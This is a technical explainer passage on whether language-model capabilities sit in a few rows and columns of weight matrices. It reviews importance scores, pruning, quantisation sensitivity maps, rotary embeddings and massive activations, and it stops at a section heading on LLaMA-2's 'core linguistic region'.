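# Whether a language model's capabilities sit in a few rows and columns of its weights

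## Weights, capabilities and importance scores

A large language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) of a text. Its predictions depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Nearly all of these weights are in rectangular tables called weight matrices. The model works by multiplying vectors (lists of numbers that represent the text so far) by one matrix after another.

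Several research groups have asked whether a particular ability, such as writing Russian or doing arithmetic, depends on some of the model's weights much more than on others. They usually give each weight an importance score, which estimates how much the model's loss on chosen data would change if that weight were altered or removed. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the data. The highest scores tend to fall on a small share of the weights, and on a heat map of a matrix they appear as thin lines along certain rows and columns. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models*, found this pattern in LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, and traced the model's command of language to a "core region" of about 1% of its weights. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, traced theory of mind, the ability to work out what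 other people believe, to as little as 0.001% of weights.

### Three claims in one

The claim that a capability sits in a few rows and columns has three parts: few weights are important, they fall in the same rows or columns, and they matter for this capability in particular. Any of these can be true while the others are false, so each needs its own evidence.

Every ranking of weights has a top 1%, so whether importance is concentrated in a few weights depends on what share of the total that 1% carries. *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) measures this share with a "top-k mass ratio", the summed scores of the top k weights in a matrix divided by the summed scores of all its weights. If importance were perfectly even, the top 1% of weights would carry 1% of the total. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the ratio was higher in the later layers and varied with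 the task.

In a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the most important 1% of weights could fill about 41 rows or be scattered, with about 41 in each row. Most of the evidence that important weights form lines comes from heat maps. In *Understanding Textual Capability Degradation in Speech LLMs via Parameter Importance Analysis*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) coloured each point by the share of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood that belonged to the top 5%, saw rows and columns stand out, and named the effect "rank clustering". They took it as a sign that linguistic competence has a low-rank structure, meaning roughly that a few directions in the matrix account for most of it. That is a further inference, since the arithmetic of gradients can produce lines even without such a structure.

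Specificity is the hardest of the three to establish. Damage to a weight that everything depends on will also ruin arithmetic, so an experimenter who tests only arithmetic will mistake it for an arithmetic weight. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) looked for small sets of model components behind a single fact in a single question format, such as France's official language in an open question. A set is necessary if switching it off spoils the answer. It is sufficient if copying its activity into a run where the prompt no longer names the country restores the answer. It is specific if neither operation affects other facts, or the same fact in other formats. For facts about official languages in one 7-billion-parameter model, switching off the sets cut accuracy on the target by 29% to 89% and changed results on everything else they checked by 8% or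 less. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for attention heads, with a steep fall on the target task while other abilities stay largely intact. But a selective fall doesn't show whether the components store the ability or only pass along something it needs.

### The matrices in one layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of layers. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 has 32 layers, and its residual stream has 4,096 entries, or dimensions.

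A layer has two parts. The first is attention, which moves information between tokens. The layer rescales the residual-stream vector x and multiplies it by the query, key and value matrices to get three new vectors. It then cuts each vector into 32 pieces of 128 numbers, one for each attention head. Within a head, the model takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of each token up to that point, divides by the square root of the head's size, and turns the results into shares that add up to one. The head's result is the average of the value vectors, weighted by those shares. The attention output matrix maps the joined results of all heads to 4,096 numbers, which the layer adds to the residual stream. In many newer models, several query heads share one key and value head, so the key and value matrices have fewer rows.

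The second part, the feed-forward block, treats each token separately. In LLaMA and similar models, the gate and up matrices each turn the residual-stream vector into a longer one. The block applies a nonlinear function to the gate matrix's output and multiplies the result entry by entry with the up matrix's output. Each entry of the product is a neuron, and the down matrix maps the neurons back to the residual stream.

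Throughout, multiplication means y = Wx, or written out for one output, yᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ. Row i of W holds the weights that feed output i. Column j holds the weights that leave input j. What a row or column stands for therefore depends on what the matrix reads and what it writes:

| Matrix | Reads | Writes | A row is | A column is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query, key, value | residual stream | heads | a head dimension | a residual-stream dimension |
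| Attention output | heads | residual stream | a residual-stream dimension | a head dimension |
| Feed-forward gate, up | residual stream | neurons | a neuron | a residual-stream dimension |
| Feed-forward down | neurons | residual stream | a residual-stream dimension | a neuron |

All layers share the residual stream, so a bright column 2,100 in the query matrix and a bright row 2,100 in the output matrix are the same dimension, and removing it everywhere affects every layer. A head dimension, by contrast, is one coordinate inside one head of one layer. "The important weights lie along a few rows" could describe either kind of dimension, and the two findings would have quite different implications for how the model works.

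Papers do not always make clear what they mean by a row or a column. Zhang and colleagues remove rows of the output matrix together with columns of the query, key and value matrices, which under the table's convention removes residual-stream dimensions. But a figure in the same paper labels one dimension as a column of both the output and the down matrix. The only index those two matrices share is the residual-stream one, so the label most likely follows the opposite convention. Wu and colleagues write Q = XW, with the vector on the left. Under that convention a column of W feeds one output, so their columns are rows in the table above.

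### Rotary position embedding

Attention as just described ignores word order. Most open models add it with rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) defines as follows. The model splits each head's query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair rotates at a different speed, from one radian per token for the fastest to roughly 1/10,000 of a radian per token for the slowest in the standard setting. After the rotation, the dot product of a query and a key depends on the two tokens' positions only through the distance between them.

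Rotation gives each row of the query and key matrices a fixed frequency. Value rows have no frequency because the model does not rotate values. Each query or key row is paired with another row of the same frequency, and the two need not be adjacent. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) compares four models that pair each coordinate in the first half of a head with the one half a head later. In a head with 128 coordinates, for example, row 5 is paired with row 69.

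### The first-order score

The most direct measure of a weight's importance is to set it to zero and see what happens to the loss L:

Iⱼ = | L(all weights) − L(all weights, but wⱼ = 0) |

Computing this for every weight would take one run of the model per weight, or seven billion runs over the data for a small LLaMA. A Taylor expansion avoids that. Hold all other weights fixed and treat the loss as a function of wⱼ alone. Let g be its slope (the gradient) and h its curvature (the second derivative) at the current value. Going from wⱼ to zero is a step of −wⱼ, so

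L(wⱼ = 0) = L − g·wⱼ + ½·h·wⱼ² − …

and the change in loss is −g·wⱼ + ½·h·wⱼ² − …. Keep only the first term and take its absolute value, and the result is the first-order score, |g·wⱼ|. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives g for every weight in a single backward pass, so the whole ranking costs little more than a bit of training. Zhang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both use this score. It always refers to particular data: the same weight has one score on Arabic text and another on arithmetic.

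A toy example shows how far off the first-order score can be. Suppose a model has one weight w and always predicts w, and the data are two examples with correct answers 0 and 2. The mean squared error is (w − 1)² + 1. Training would bring w to 1, where the loss is 1 and the slope g is zero. The first-order score is then 0, yet setting w to zero doubles the loss to 2. If w is 2 instead, the slope is 2 and the score is 4, but setting w to zero leaves the loss unchanged at 2. Adding the second-order term corrects both errors. The curvature h is 2 everywhere, so −g·w + ½·h·w² is +1 in the first case and 0 in the second, which are the true changes in loss.

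A Taylor expansion is reliable for small steps and small effects, but removing the top-ranked weights severely damages the model. It is therefore safer to use the score to rank weights than to predict how much damage their removal would cause, and the ranking itself still needs to be checked by experiment.

### The diagonal Fisher score

Training pushes the average gradient towards zero. Where it has succeeded, g·wⱼ says little and the curvature term decides how much the loss rises. The full table of second derivatives, the Hessian, has one entry for every pair of weights, which is hopeless for billions of weights. Kim, Hooper and colleagues (2024), in *SqueezeLLM*, a method for compressing language models, set out the usual chain of shortcuts. They take the gradient as zero, replace the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix, which needs only gradients, and keep only the diagonal of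 that, one number per weight:

Fⱼ = average over examples of (∂ℓ/∂wⱼ)²

where ℓ is the loss on one example. The order of operations is the point. The gradient is squared for each example and averaged afterwards, so opposite pulls do not cancel. In the toy model at w = 1, one example pulls with a gradient of +2 and the other with −2. Their average is 0, but the average of their squares is 4. The square of an average can never exceed the average of the squares, so a weight with a tiny Fisher score cannot have a large average gradient on the same data, while the reverse happens easily.

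Wu and colleagues rank weights by Fⱼ. Three things can go wrong with that.

The gradient may not be near zero. *MoreauPruner* (2024), a pruning method, drops the assumption that it is, on the grounds that the text used for scoring usually lies outside the training data. This is a reasonable concern for theory-of-mind stories, which are a narrow and unusual sample of text.

Fⱼ can also be a poor stand-in for curvature. Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fishers for Free?* that the standard Fisher matrix takes its answers from the model's own predictions, whereas the "empirical" one, which needs less computation and is used in most importance studies, takes the correct answers from the data. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) argue in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* that the empirical matrix does not in general capture second-order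 information. In the toy model, for example, if both correct answers are 1, each example's gradient is zero at w = 1. The empirical score is therefore zero, but the curvature is still 2 and removing the weight still raises the loss from 0 to 1.

Finally, Fⱼ leaves out the size of the weight. The Taylor expansion has the term ½·h·wⱼ², but ranking by Fⱼ alone drops wⱼ² and so compares the effects of changing every weight by the same small amount. A weight that is already almost zero can rank first, even though zeroing it would change almost nothing. Wu and colleagues replace the selected weights with the mean of the other weights in the matrix. That mean is usually close to zero, so the missing factor matters for their test too.

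### Origins in pruning

Both scores were developed for pruning, the practice of deleting weights to make a network smaller, rather than for finding capabilities. *Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla, 1989) gave each of the 2,578 adjustable weights in a handwritten-digit recognition network a "saliency" of ½·h·w² and deleted those with the lowest. This did much less harm than deleting the smallest weights, and random deletion did too much harm to plot on the same graph. The summed saliencies predicted the rise in error well for roughly the first 800 deletions, about 30% of the network, and then underestimated it.

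Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) argued for the first-order version of the score, (g·w)², in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*. In image-recognition networks, they measured a correlation above 93% between their estimates and a reliable estimate of the true importance of filters, groups of weights that act together. This is good evidence that the score ranks filters by importance, though in image-recognition networks rather than language models.

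Pruning, however, uses the bottom of the ranking to find weights that are safe to remove, and a local approximation works best for those weights. Studies that localise capabilities use the top of the ranking.

### Weights that matter together

All these scores assess weights one at a time, which can be misleading even when the score is the exact loss change from zeroing a weight. For example, a unit might add two weights and cap the sum at 1. If both weights are 1 and the correct output is 1, deleting either one leaves the output unchanged, so each has an importance of exactly zero, but deleting both drops the output to 0. The first-order and Fisher scores are also zero, because small changes to the weights don't change the output. Models with backup copies of a mechanism would behave like this, and a ranking would place the copies near the bottom.

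Adding the effects of removing single weights can also overestimate the effect of removing them together. Suppose the output is the difference between two weights, both equal to 5, the correct answer is 0, and the loss is squared error. Removing either weight alone raises the loss by 25. The two increases add up to 50, but removing both weights leaves the loss unchanged, because the Hessian's off-diagonal term for the pair cancels the two single effects.

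Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1992), found large off-diagonal entries in every problem they tried. One was a nine-weight network that computes exclusive-or, a function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Using the diagonal score led to deleting the wrong weight, and no amount of retraining could then bring the error back to zero. But when Wu and colleagues sampled 100 weights from each matrix of an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3, they found that the diagonal entries were orders of magnitude larger than the off-diagonal ones.

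That is reassuring for single weights but less so for a large set, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of weights. If every off-diagonal entry were a thousandth of the diagonal ones and their effects all had the same sign, the pairs would outweigh the single effects in any set of more than about a thousand equal weights. The selection for that LLaMA model started from three weights in every 100,000, or some 200,000 in total. A random sample is also weak evidence about weights that share a row or column, which are common in a selection concentrated in a few rows and columns.

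### Masks and the ablation test

For an experiment, researchers turn the scores into a mask, a table of ones and zeros the same shape as the weights, with a one for each selected weight. They usually select the top k per cent of weights, either within each matrix or across the whole model. Zhang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues select within each matrix, so every matrix contributes the same share. This keeps a few matrices with large gradients from filling the mask, but it also selects weights in matrices that may not matter, and the mask can no longer show which layers are important. *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* (Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng, 2026) ranks all the model's weights in one list and selects the top 0.1% to 5%, so some matrices can contribute more than others. Two 1% masks from different papers may therefore have very few weights in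 common.

Some masks are made by subtracting one mask from another. Wu and colleagues found that their first theory-of-mind mask also damaged ordinary text prediction, so they built a second mask from general web text and removed its weights from the first. The subtraction is meant to leave only the weights specific to theory of mind. How well it works depends on the cutoff for the general mask, because a weight that falls just short of that cutoff stays in the theory-of-mind mask.

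The researchers then ablate the selected weights, which means overwriting them, usually with zeros, and measure what the model can still do. The standard design compares three sets of equal size, taken from the top of the ranking, from the bottom, and at random. Wang and colleagues ran it on a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model that they had trained to take speech as well as text. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model predicts text well. On text input, the intact model's perplexity was 3.65. It rose to 3.81 when they ablated the bottom 3% of weights, to 6.39 when they ablated a random 3%, and to about 268,000 when they ablated the top 3%.

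The random set rules out the possibility that removing any 3% of the weights would ruin the model. The ranking clearly identifies weights the model cannot work without, and there are few of them. The test doesn't measure their alignment with rows and columns, because it removes individual weights wherever they lie. It also can't show whether the weights are specific to one capability, because a model with a perplexity of 268,000 no longer produces language and would fail any test.

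The fair control for removing a row or column is removing another whole row or column. Removing random weights spread across a matrix takes a little from every output, whereas removing a row eliminates one output entirely. Bayram ran this kind of control on the dimensions of attention heads, zeroing activity inside the heads rather than changing the weights. The model had to recall a password buried in a long text, and the test targeted the heads that retrieve it. Zeroing the 32 slowest-rotating of the 128 dimensions in those heads cut recall from 100% to 18%. Zeroing 32 random dimensions in the same heads left recall at 98%, and zeroing the slow dimensions in other heads of the same layers had no effect.

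## Sensitivity maps from weight compression

Researchers who compress language models found sensitive rows and columns before anyone looked for capabilities in them. Their usual method is quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits. Kim and colleagues note that the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA takes up at least 130 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. At 3 bits it would need less than a fifth of that, but the method would have to round each weight to one of only eight values. Most weights can be rounded this way without much harm to the model. Researchers map the sensitivity of every weight to find the few that can't, and store those at full precision.

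Dettmers, Svirschevski and colleagues (2023) drew such a map for LLaMA-65B in *SpQR*. They ran the model on 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens from C4, a large collection of ordinary web text. They didn't test a skill or compare different kinds of text, so the patterns they found can't be evidence of where a particular skill sits.

### The SpQR score

SpQR scores one weight matrix at a time. Let X hold the inputs that the matrix W receives, with one column per token. The sensitivity of a weight is the smallest change in the matrix's outputs that is possible once that weight has its rounded value:

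sᵢⱼ = minimum of ‖WX − W′X‖² over all W′ with w′ᵢⱼ = round(wᵢⱼ)

The other weights in W′ may take any values, rounded or not, to make up for the error. This matters because the inputs to a language model's matrices are strongly correlated, and rounding one weight up can often cancel the effect of rounding another down. The minimum has an exact solution, which comes from the same line of work as Hassibi and Stork's pruning method. Up to a constant, it is

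sᵢⱼ = (wᵢⱼ − round(wᵢⱼ))² / [(XXᵀ)⁻¹]ⱼⱼ

The numerator is the squared rounding error of the weight, and the denominator depends only on the column j. If the inputs are uncorrelated, dividing by the denominator is the same as multiplying by the sum of squares of input j over all tokens, so a weight scores high when it has a large rounding error or a large input. If the other inputs almost reproduce input j, changing their weights can offset the rounding error, so the score is lower.

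The formula measures damage to the output of one matrix, without using the loss or a gradient. It counts damage to an output equally whether or not later layers use that output.

### Patterns in LLaMA-65B

Dettmers and colleagues describe the patterns mainly from the attention output matrix of the last layer. Some rows were sensitive along their whole length and others only in segments, some of which matched particular attention heads. Sensitive columns ran through all the rows and tended to coincide with input dimensions that carry unusually large values. To fit the matrix into one picture, they kept only the highest score in each square of 32 × 32 weights. This makes the lines look fuller than they are, because one sensitive weight colours a whole square of 1,024, but the lines also appear in the close-ups, which skip this step.

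Whole attention heads stood out as bands 128 weights wide, the size of one head. The bands were horizontal in the query and key matrices and vertical in the attention output matrix, as expected from what those matrices read and write. The value and feed-forward matrices had no such bands. Sensitivity also varied considerably between weights inside a band.

In Dettmers and colleagues' formula, the denominator is the same for every row of a query or key matrix, because all the rows receive the same inputs. A band of sensitive rows therefore shows only that the rounding errors in those rows are larger. Dettmers and colleagues suggest that these heads may have more important functions, which may well be true, but the score doesn't measure that.

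The query and key matrices also had a pattern that repeated every 64 rows. This matches LLaMA's rotary pairs, since rows 64 apart in the same head rotate at the same speed. The slowly rotating rows were typically more sensitive. Dettmers and colleagues make what they call an educated guess that the fast-rotating rows depend more on position and less on the content the weights extract.

The remaining sensitive weights were scattered, many near the right-hand edge of the matrix. The rounding algorithm, GPTQ, caused this concentration at the edge. It rounds a matrix column by column from left to right, adjusting the remaining columns to compensate for the error so far. The last columns therefore accumulate the most error and have the fewest columns left to compensate for it. When the researchers shuffled the column order, the excess at the edge disappeared.

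### Few weights, and only partly in lines

In some cases, 1% of the weights accounted for over 75% of the total rounding error. This is strong evidence of concentration within those matrices, but it is unclear how common such concentration is, and the error in a matrix's output is only loosely related to the loss.

The study also contains a rare direct test of whether sensitive weights line up in rows and columns. Dettmers and colleagues rounded most weights to 3 bits and kept the rest at 16 bits, choosing which to keep as whole columns, as whole rows, or individually. Perplexity fell significantly faster when they chose weights individually, even after counting the extra memory needed to record each weight's position. Individual selection would have helped little if the sensitive weights had filled entire rows and columns. The row and column patterns are real, but much of the sensitivity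 lies outside them or in short stretches of them.

The compressed LLaMA-65B kept fewer than 1% of its weights at 16 bits and averaged 3.9 bits per weight. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 3.68, compared with 3.53 for the original model and 3.83 for GPTQ alone at 4 bits.

### How rounding produces rows

The score uses no backward signal, so the reason some rows are sensitive must lie in the matrix itself. The most likely explanation is the spacing of the rounded values. In these experiments, the weights in each row were rounded to that row's own set of eight values, spaced evenly between its smallest and largest weight.

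Suppose a row's weights run from −0.07 to 0.07. Eight evenly spaced values across that range have seven gaps of 0.14 / 7 = 0.02 between them. Adding one weight of 0.35 widens the range to 0.42 and each gap to 0.06. Typical rounding errors then triple along the whole row, and the squared errors in the score grow ninefold, although the other weights haven't changed.

Weights of this kind are common. In the LLaMA-7B matrices that Kim and colleagues plotted, at least 99% of the weights fell within about a tenth of the full range, so a few extreme values stretched the scale for the rest. A row with a stretched scale would be brightest where it crosses columns with large inputs, which may be why some of the partial rows match individual heads.

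Dettmers and colleagues saw the effect of spacing when they mapped the query matrix of layer 40 twice in the same model, changing only how the rounded values were grouped. With one set of values per row, the error spread along entire rows. With a separate set for every 128 consecutive weights in a row, a single high-variance input dimension raised the sensitivity of a vertical band 128 columns wide.

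In *SliM-LLM*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2024) also leave out the backward signal, but they score each weight by the effect of removing it, so the scores don't depend on the spacing of rounded values. In LLaMA-7B they found high scores clustered around certain columns (input channels), including 2,100, 3,218 and 3,853 in the attention projection of layer 2. They attribute the clusters to extreme values in the inputs.

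### Slow rotary rows

The spacing argument also applies to the rotary pattern. The model rotates queries and keys after multiplying by the query and key matrices, so the SpQR score doesn't take the rotation into account. If slow rows score higher, their rounding errors must be larger, which suggests that they contain larger weights.

Later work makes this plausible. Jonasson (2025), in *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, looked at the queries and keys themselves and found that their largest values sit in the same few slow pairs of coordinates across many heads and layers. Most of these pairs rotate so slowly that they never complete a full turn within the longest text the model accepts. For a rotation speed of θ radians per token, that means

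θ < 2π / (context length)

LLaMA-2-7B accepts 4,096 tokens and has 64 pairs per head. With the standard rotation speeds, the 18 slowest pairs satisfy the condition. In Phi-1, a small model from Microsoft, Jonasson found a sharp increase in size where the bound predicts one, between a pair that turns slightly more than once and the next slower pair.

These slow pairs can lower the attention scores of distant tokens throughout the text. A fast pair can't separate nearby tokens from distant ones on its own, because it contributes the same amount to the score each time it comes full circle. In the Phi-1 head that Jonasson studied most closely, one slow pair also raised the scores of only two tokens out of more than 800, the start marker and the first line break, which then received a large share of the attention.

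So large weights in slow rotary rows are a general feature of how these models use position. This matters for the theory-of-mind weights of Wu and colleagues, who also link those weights to particular rotary frequencies.

### Sensitive channels in LLaMA-2

In *Rethinking Channel Dimensions to Isolate Outliers for Low-Bit Weight Quantization*, Heo, Kim and colleagues (2023) mapped the sensitivity of LLaMA-2-7B's weights using the diagonal Fisher score, which does include the backward signal. Their plots have inputs as rows and outputs as columns, so the "sensitive rows" in their text are columns under the y = Wx convention.

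The largest inputs went into the query, key and value matrices and the feed-forward down matrix. The input dimensions with extreme values largely matched the sensitive columns of those matrices, but some query and key matrices that received extreme inputs were still most sensitive along rows. Matrices with mild inputs had a mixture of sensitive rows and columns, and the dominant direction could differ between layers for the same type of matrix.

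Heo and colleagues then checked whether this mattered for compression. Normally, the weights that share a set of rounded values lie along a row, so an extreme input affects some group in every row. Grouping along columns instead confines the effect to a few groups. At 4 bits, applying column grouping only to the matrices with extreme inputs raised LLaMA-2-7B's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 44.54% to 45.21%. Applying it to every matrix lowered the score to 44.38%. The uncompressed model scored 45.98%. The differences are small, but they agree with the maps, in which columns dominate in only some matrices.

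### Why gradient-based scores draw stripes

The capability studies use gradients, and for gradients the stripes follow from the chain rule. Take one token, and let δᵢ be the backward signal, the slope of the loss with respect to the output yᵢ. Increasing Wᵢⱼ by a small amount raises yᵢ by xⱼ times that amount, which in turn changes the loss by δᵢ times as much again. So

∂ℓ/∂Wᵢⱼ = δᵢ · xⱼ

The gradient of the whole matrix is an outer product, a table in which each entry is the product of one number from the list δ and one from the list x. A large x₅ makes the entries in column 5 larger, and a large δ₂ does the same for row 2. For a longer text, the gradient is the sum of one such table per token.

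In *ScaleBITS*, Li, Chou and colleagues (2026) use this equation to explain their maps of Google's Gemma2-9B, in which sensitive weights cluster in a few rows and columns. Their score multiplies the gradient by the rounding error, so it is the product of |δᵢ|, |xⱼ| and the error. They suggest that Huang and colleagues found only sensitive columns because a score without δ leaves out the row factor.

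With one token per example, the Fisher score is therefore

Fᵢⱼ = average of (δᵢ² · xⱼ²)

If the backward signals and the inputs vary independently, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

Fᵢⱼ = (average of δᵢ²) × (average of xⱼ²) = rᵢ · cⱼ

Each weight's score is then the product of a number for its row and a number for its column. When an example has many tokens, squaring the sum also creates cross terms between tokens. The result still holds if backward signals at different tokens are uncorrelated and average to zero, and if the typical sizes don't depend on position in the text.

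The first-order score |g·w| averages the gradient before taking its size, but the stripes remain even when the gradient averages out to zero. Suppose the true average gradient of every weight is zero, and an experimenter estimates it from N independent single-token examples. The estimate will differ from zero by random noise of typical size √(rᵢcⱼ/N), which is larger along rows with strong backward signals and columns with strong inputs.

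A 4 × 4 matrix is enough to see the pattern. Let all the weights have the same size, let the inputs have sizes 1, 1, 1 and 20, and let the backward signals have sizes 1, 1, 6 and 1. With weights of size 1, the first-order scores for one token are:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Output 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Output 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 120 |
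| Output 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 |

The top seven of the sixteen entries are exactly those in column 4 and row 3. The Fisher scores are the squares of these numbers and give the same ranking. Yet the weights are all the same size, and the example involves no task.

The scores are also heavily concentrated in the top entry, which accounts for 58% of the total first-order score and 92% of the total Fisher score. Fisher scores exaggerate the concentration because they square the differences. One large input and one large backward signal are therefore enough to make important weights few and aligned.

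The visible pattern depends on the cutoff. The top four weights form only the column, and the row appears when the selection grows to seven. If the backward signals were the more uneven of the two lists, the row would appear first. Both lists change from layer to layer, which could explain the switches of direction that Heo and colleagues observed.

Wang and colleagues claim that such lines indicate a low-rank structure in the model. In the example, the table of scores has rank one because it is an outer product, but the weight matrix need not have low rank. We can choose the signs of the sixteen weights so that the matrix has full rank, and every score stays the same for the same inputs and backward signals.

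Real maps fit this account. *Activation- and Influence-Aware Ranks (AIR)* (Harder, Becking and colleagues, 2026) plots the weights of LLaMA-7B's layer 10 and a measure of their influence closely related to weight times gradient. The weight sizes look fairly uniform, but the influence forms bands and clusters, most clearly in the feed-forward matrices. The data were 256 samples of Wikipedia text, again not chosen for a particular task. The plots combine blocks of 512 × 512 weights, so they can show broad bands but not single rows.

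Harder and colleagues, whose compression method weights errors by influence, also compared different scores for it. At 60% of the original parameters, perplexity was 11.27 with the first-order score, the Fisher score and their own default. It was 14.02 when they replaced influence with the size of the weights, and 13.80 when they used a constant. The equal results fit the idea that gradient-based scores share most of their structure, though they don't prove that the three maps are identical.

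Backward signals and inputs aren't really independent, because training works by finding correlations between them. A weight that handles one kind of content should receive large inputs and large backward signals on the same tokens, which would raise its score above rᵢcⱼ. That excess is a better place to look for a capability than the stripes, which the row and column factors produce by themselves.

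### Outlier dimensions and massive activations

The input sizes in the toy example, with one value 20 times the rest, are realistic. Heo and colleagues write that earlier work on OPT, a family of models from Meta, found a few dimensions with values up to 20 times larger than the others. Researchers call these outlier dimensions.

Some individual values are far more extreme. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a few up to 100,000 times larger than others, and named them massive activations. In LLaMA-2-7B they occur in two of the 4,096 residual-stream dimensions, 1,415 and 2,533, and only at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Their values stay nearly the same whatever the text and, according to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), through most of the middle layers.

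A massive activation produces a sensitive column because of how a layer rescales its input. Suppose a token has the value 1,000 in one dimension and values of about 1 in the other 4,095. The layer divides the vector by its root mean square, which is about 15.7. The large value becomes about 64, and the others shrink to about 0.06. The matrix receives a vector with practically one non-zero entry, and the gradient for that token fills one column. An ordinary dimension has a mean square of about 1 after rescaling, so over 2,048 tokens its squares add up to about 2,048. The massive activation contributes about 4,100 from a single token. (The layer also multiplies each dimension by a learned factor, which can reduce the difference.)

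This works differently for the query, key and value matrices, which read the residual stream in attention. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention share is always one and its query has no effect on the loss. Its massive activation therefore adds nothing to the gradient of the query matrix. Later tokens use its key and value. They also attend to it heavily, and their backward signals add up at the first token (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026, *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*). For the key and value matrices, an extreme input can thus coincide with a strong backward signal. In the query matrix, a bright column must come from other tokens, such as the first full stop, or from dimensions that are large throughout the text.

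In the matrices that write to the residual stream, the same dimension is a row, and that row may not be bright. McClendon and colleagues measured the gradient along the rows that write the largest dimensions and found its pull to be about a hundredth as strong as that of weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights during training. A row can therefore maintain a massive activation and still have small average gradients, so its first-order score could be low even if removing it would do great harm.

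### Where the outliers come from

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces massive activations to a few early feed-forward blocks. In these blocks, the product of the gate and up matrices' outputs grows roughly with the square of the input along one direction. A token that aligns with that direction gets an enormous value. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the value persists through later layers. After rescaling, the attention heads receive almost identical inputs from all such tokens, whatever words they stand for.

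A head's attention shares must add up to one, even when no earlier token is relevant. In that case, heads attend to a token with little content, usually the first, which researchers call an attention sink. Sun and colleagues found that massive activations draw attention to their tokens, and that the values read from those tokens act as a constant bias that the model needs. McClendon and colleagues report that when Sun and colleagues built explicit biases into the architecture, the massive activations didn't form.

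*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gives further evidence that the outliers have a function. It tested whether they were a side effect of using the residual stream for too many purposes, by giving models of 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for the answer. The models formed the same fixed-dimension outlier at the start token inside the new channel, and pressure to keep that channel sparse made the outlier stronger. Outlier dimensions in the last layer may also help to predict very common tokens, according to work cited in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026).

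A need for a bias doesn't explain why the large values sit in single dimensions, since the same information could be spread over thousands of dimensions and no column would stand out. McClendon and colleagues review two results that point to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales updates separately for each weight. One group ruled out limited numerical precision and the rescaling step inside the model's layers as causes of the alignment with single dimensions, and attributed it to Adam. Another group trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens with a different algorithm and got none of the usual outliers. The bias and Adam accounts can both be right, with the model benefiting from something large at the sink token and Adam tending to concentrate it in a few dimensions.

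Chance determines which dimensions these are. McClendon and colleagues compared three copies of Pythia-410m, an open research model, that differed only in the random seed for training. The three largest dimensions differed from copy to copy. In one copy, the final top three were already the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000. The dimensions didn't depend on the input text. In a smaller model that the researchers trained themselves, the top three were the same across ten unrelated passages.

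The size of massive activations also depends partly on how the model is trained. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) puts them at 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical value in a layer. In the small models of McClendon and colleagues, the peak was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the weight-decay setting, so four times as much decay would halve it. With no decay, they saw no peak within the training run.

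### The baseline for a task map

A gradient-based map of LLaMA on arithmetic problems would thus contain stripes even if no weight in the model were specific to arithmetic, because the same outlier dimensions would be large and would produce high scores in the same columns. The slow rotary rows might well stand out too. Stripes alone don't show that a task is localised. A map of the same model made from ordinary text, with the same score, would provide a baseline, and only differences between the two maps could indicate weights specific to arithmetic.

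Some of the sensitivity may well be specific to the task, because the choice of text affects which weights need protecting. Heo and colleagues compressed a 13-billion-parameter coding model to 3 bits, using their method on top of GPTQ. The model solved 53.7% of a set of coding tasks when general text guided the compression, and 62.2% when programming problems did. Task data made a difference of only 0.7 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter version (46.3% against 47.0%) and for a 13-billion-parameter mathematics model (56.8% against 57.5%).

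Ablation doesn't remove the problem, because the shared stripes can be essential. McClendon and colleagues note that removing massive activations can degrade a model, and in some models even a single weight that helps produce one is essential. Zeroing the brightest columns of an arithmetic map could ruin the model's arithmetic simply by destroying its attention sinks.

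## The core linguistic region of LLaMA-2

A group at Fudan University published two accounts of its search for the weights behind LLaMA-2's language ability. The first, from October 2023, defines the "core linguistic region" as the weights that change least when the model is trained on more text in several languages. The second, from 2024, defines it as the weights with the highest first-order scores. In both accounts, the region is about 1% of the model and lies along certain rows and columns, and damaging it leaves the model unable to produce language.

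After training on at most a few thousand Chinese questions and answers, LLaMA-7B would sometimes switch from Chinese to another language in the middle of a reply, but the meaning stayed correct. This error led Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) to suspect that one part of the model handles patterns common to all languages. They looked for it in *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models*.

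### Two definitions of the region

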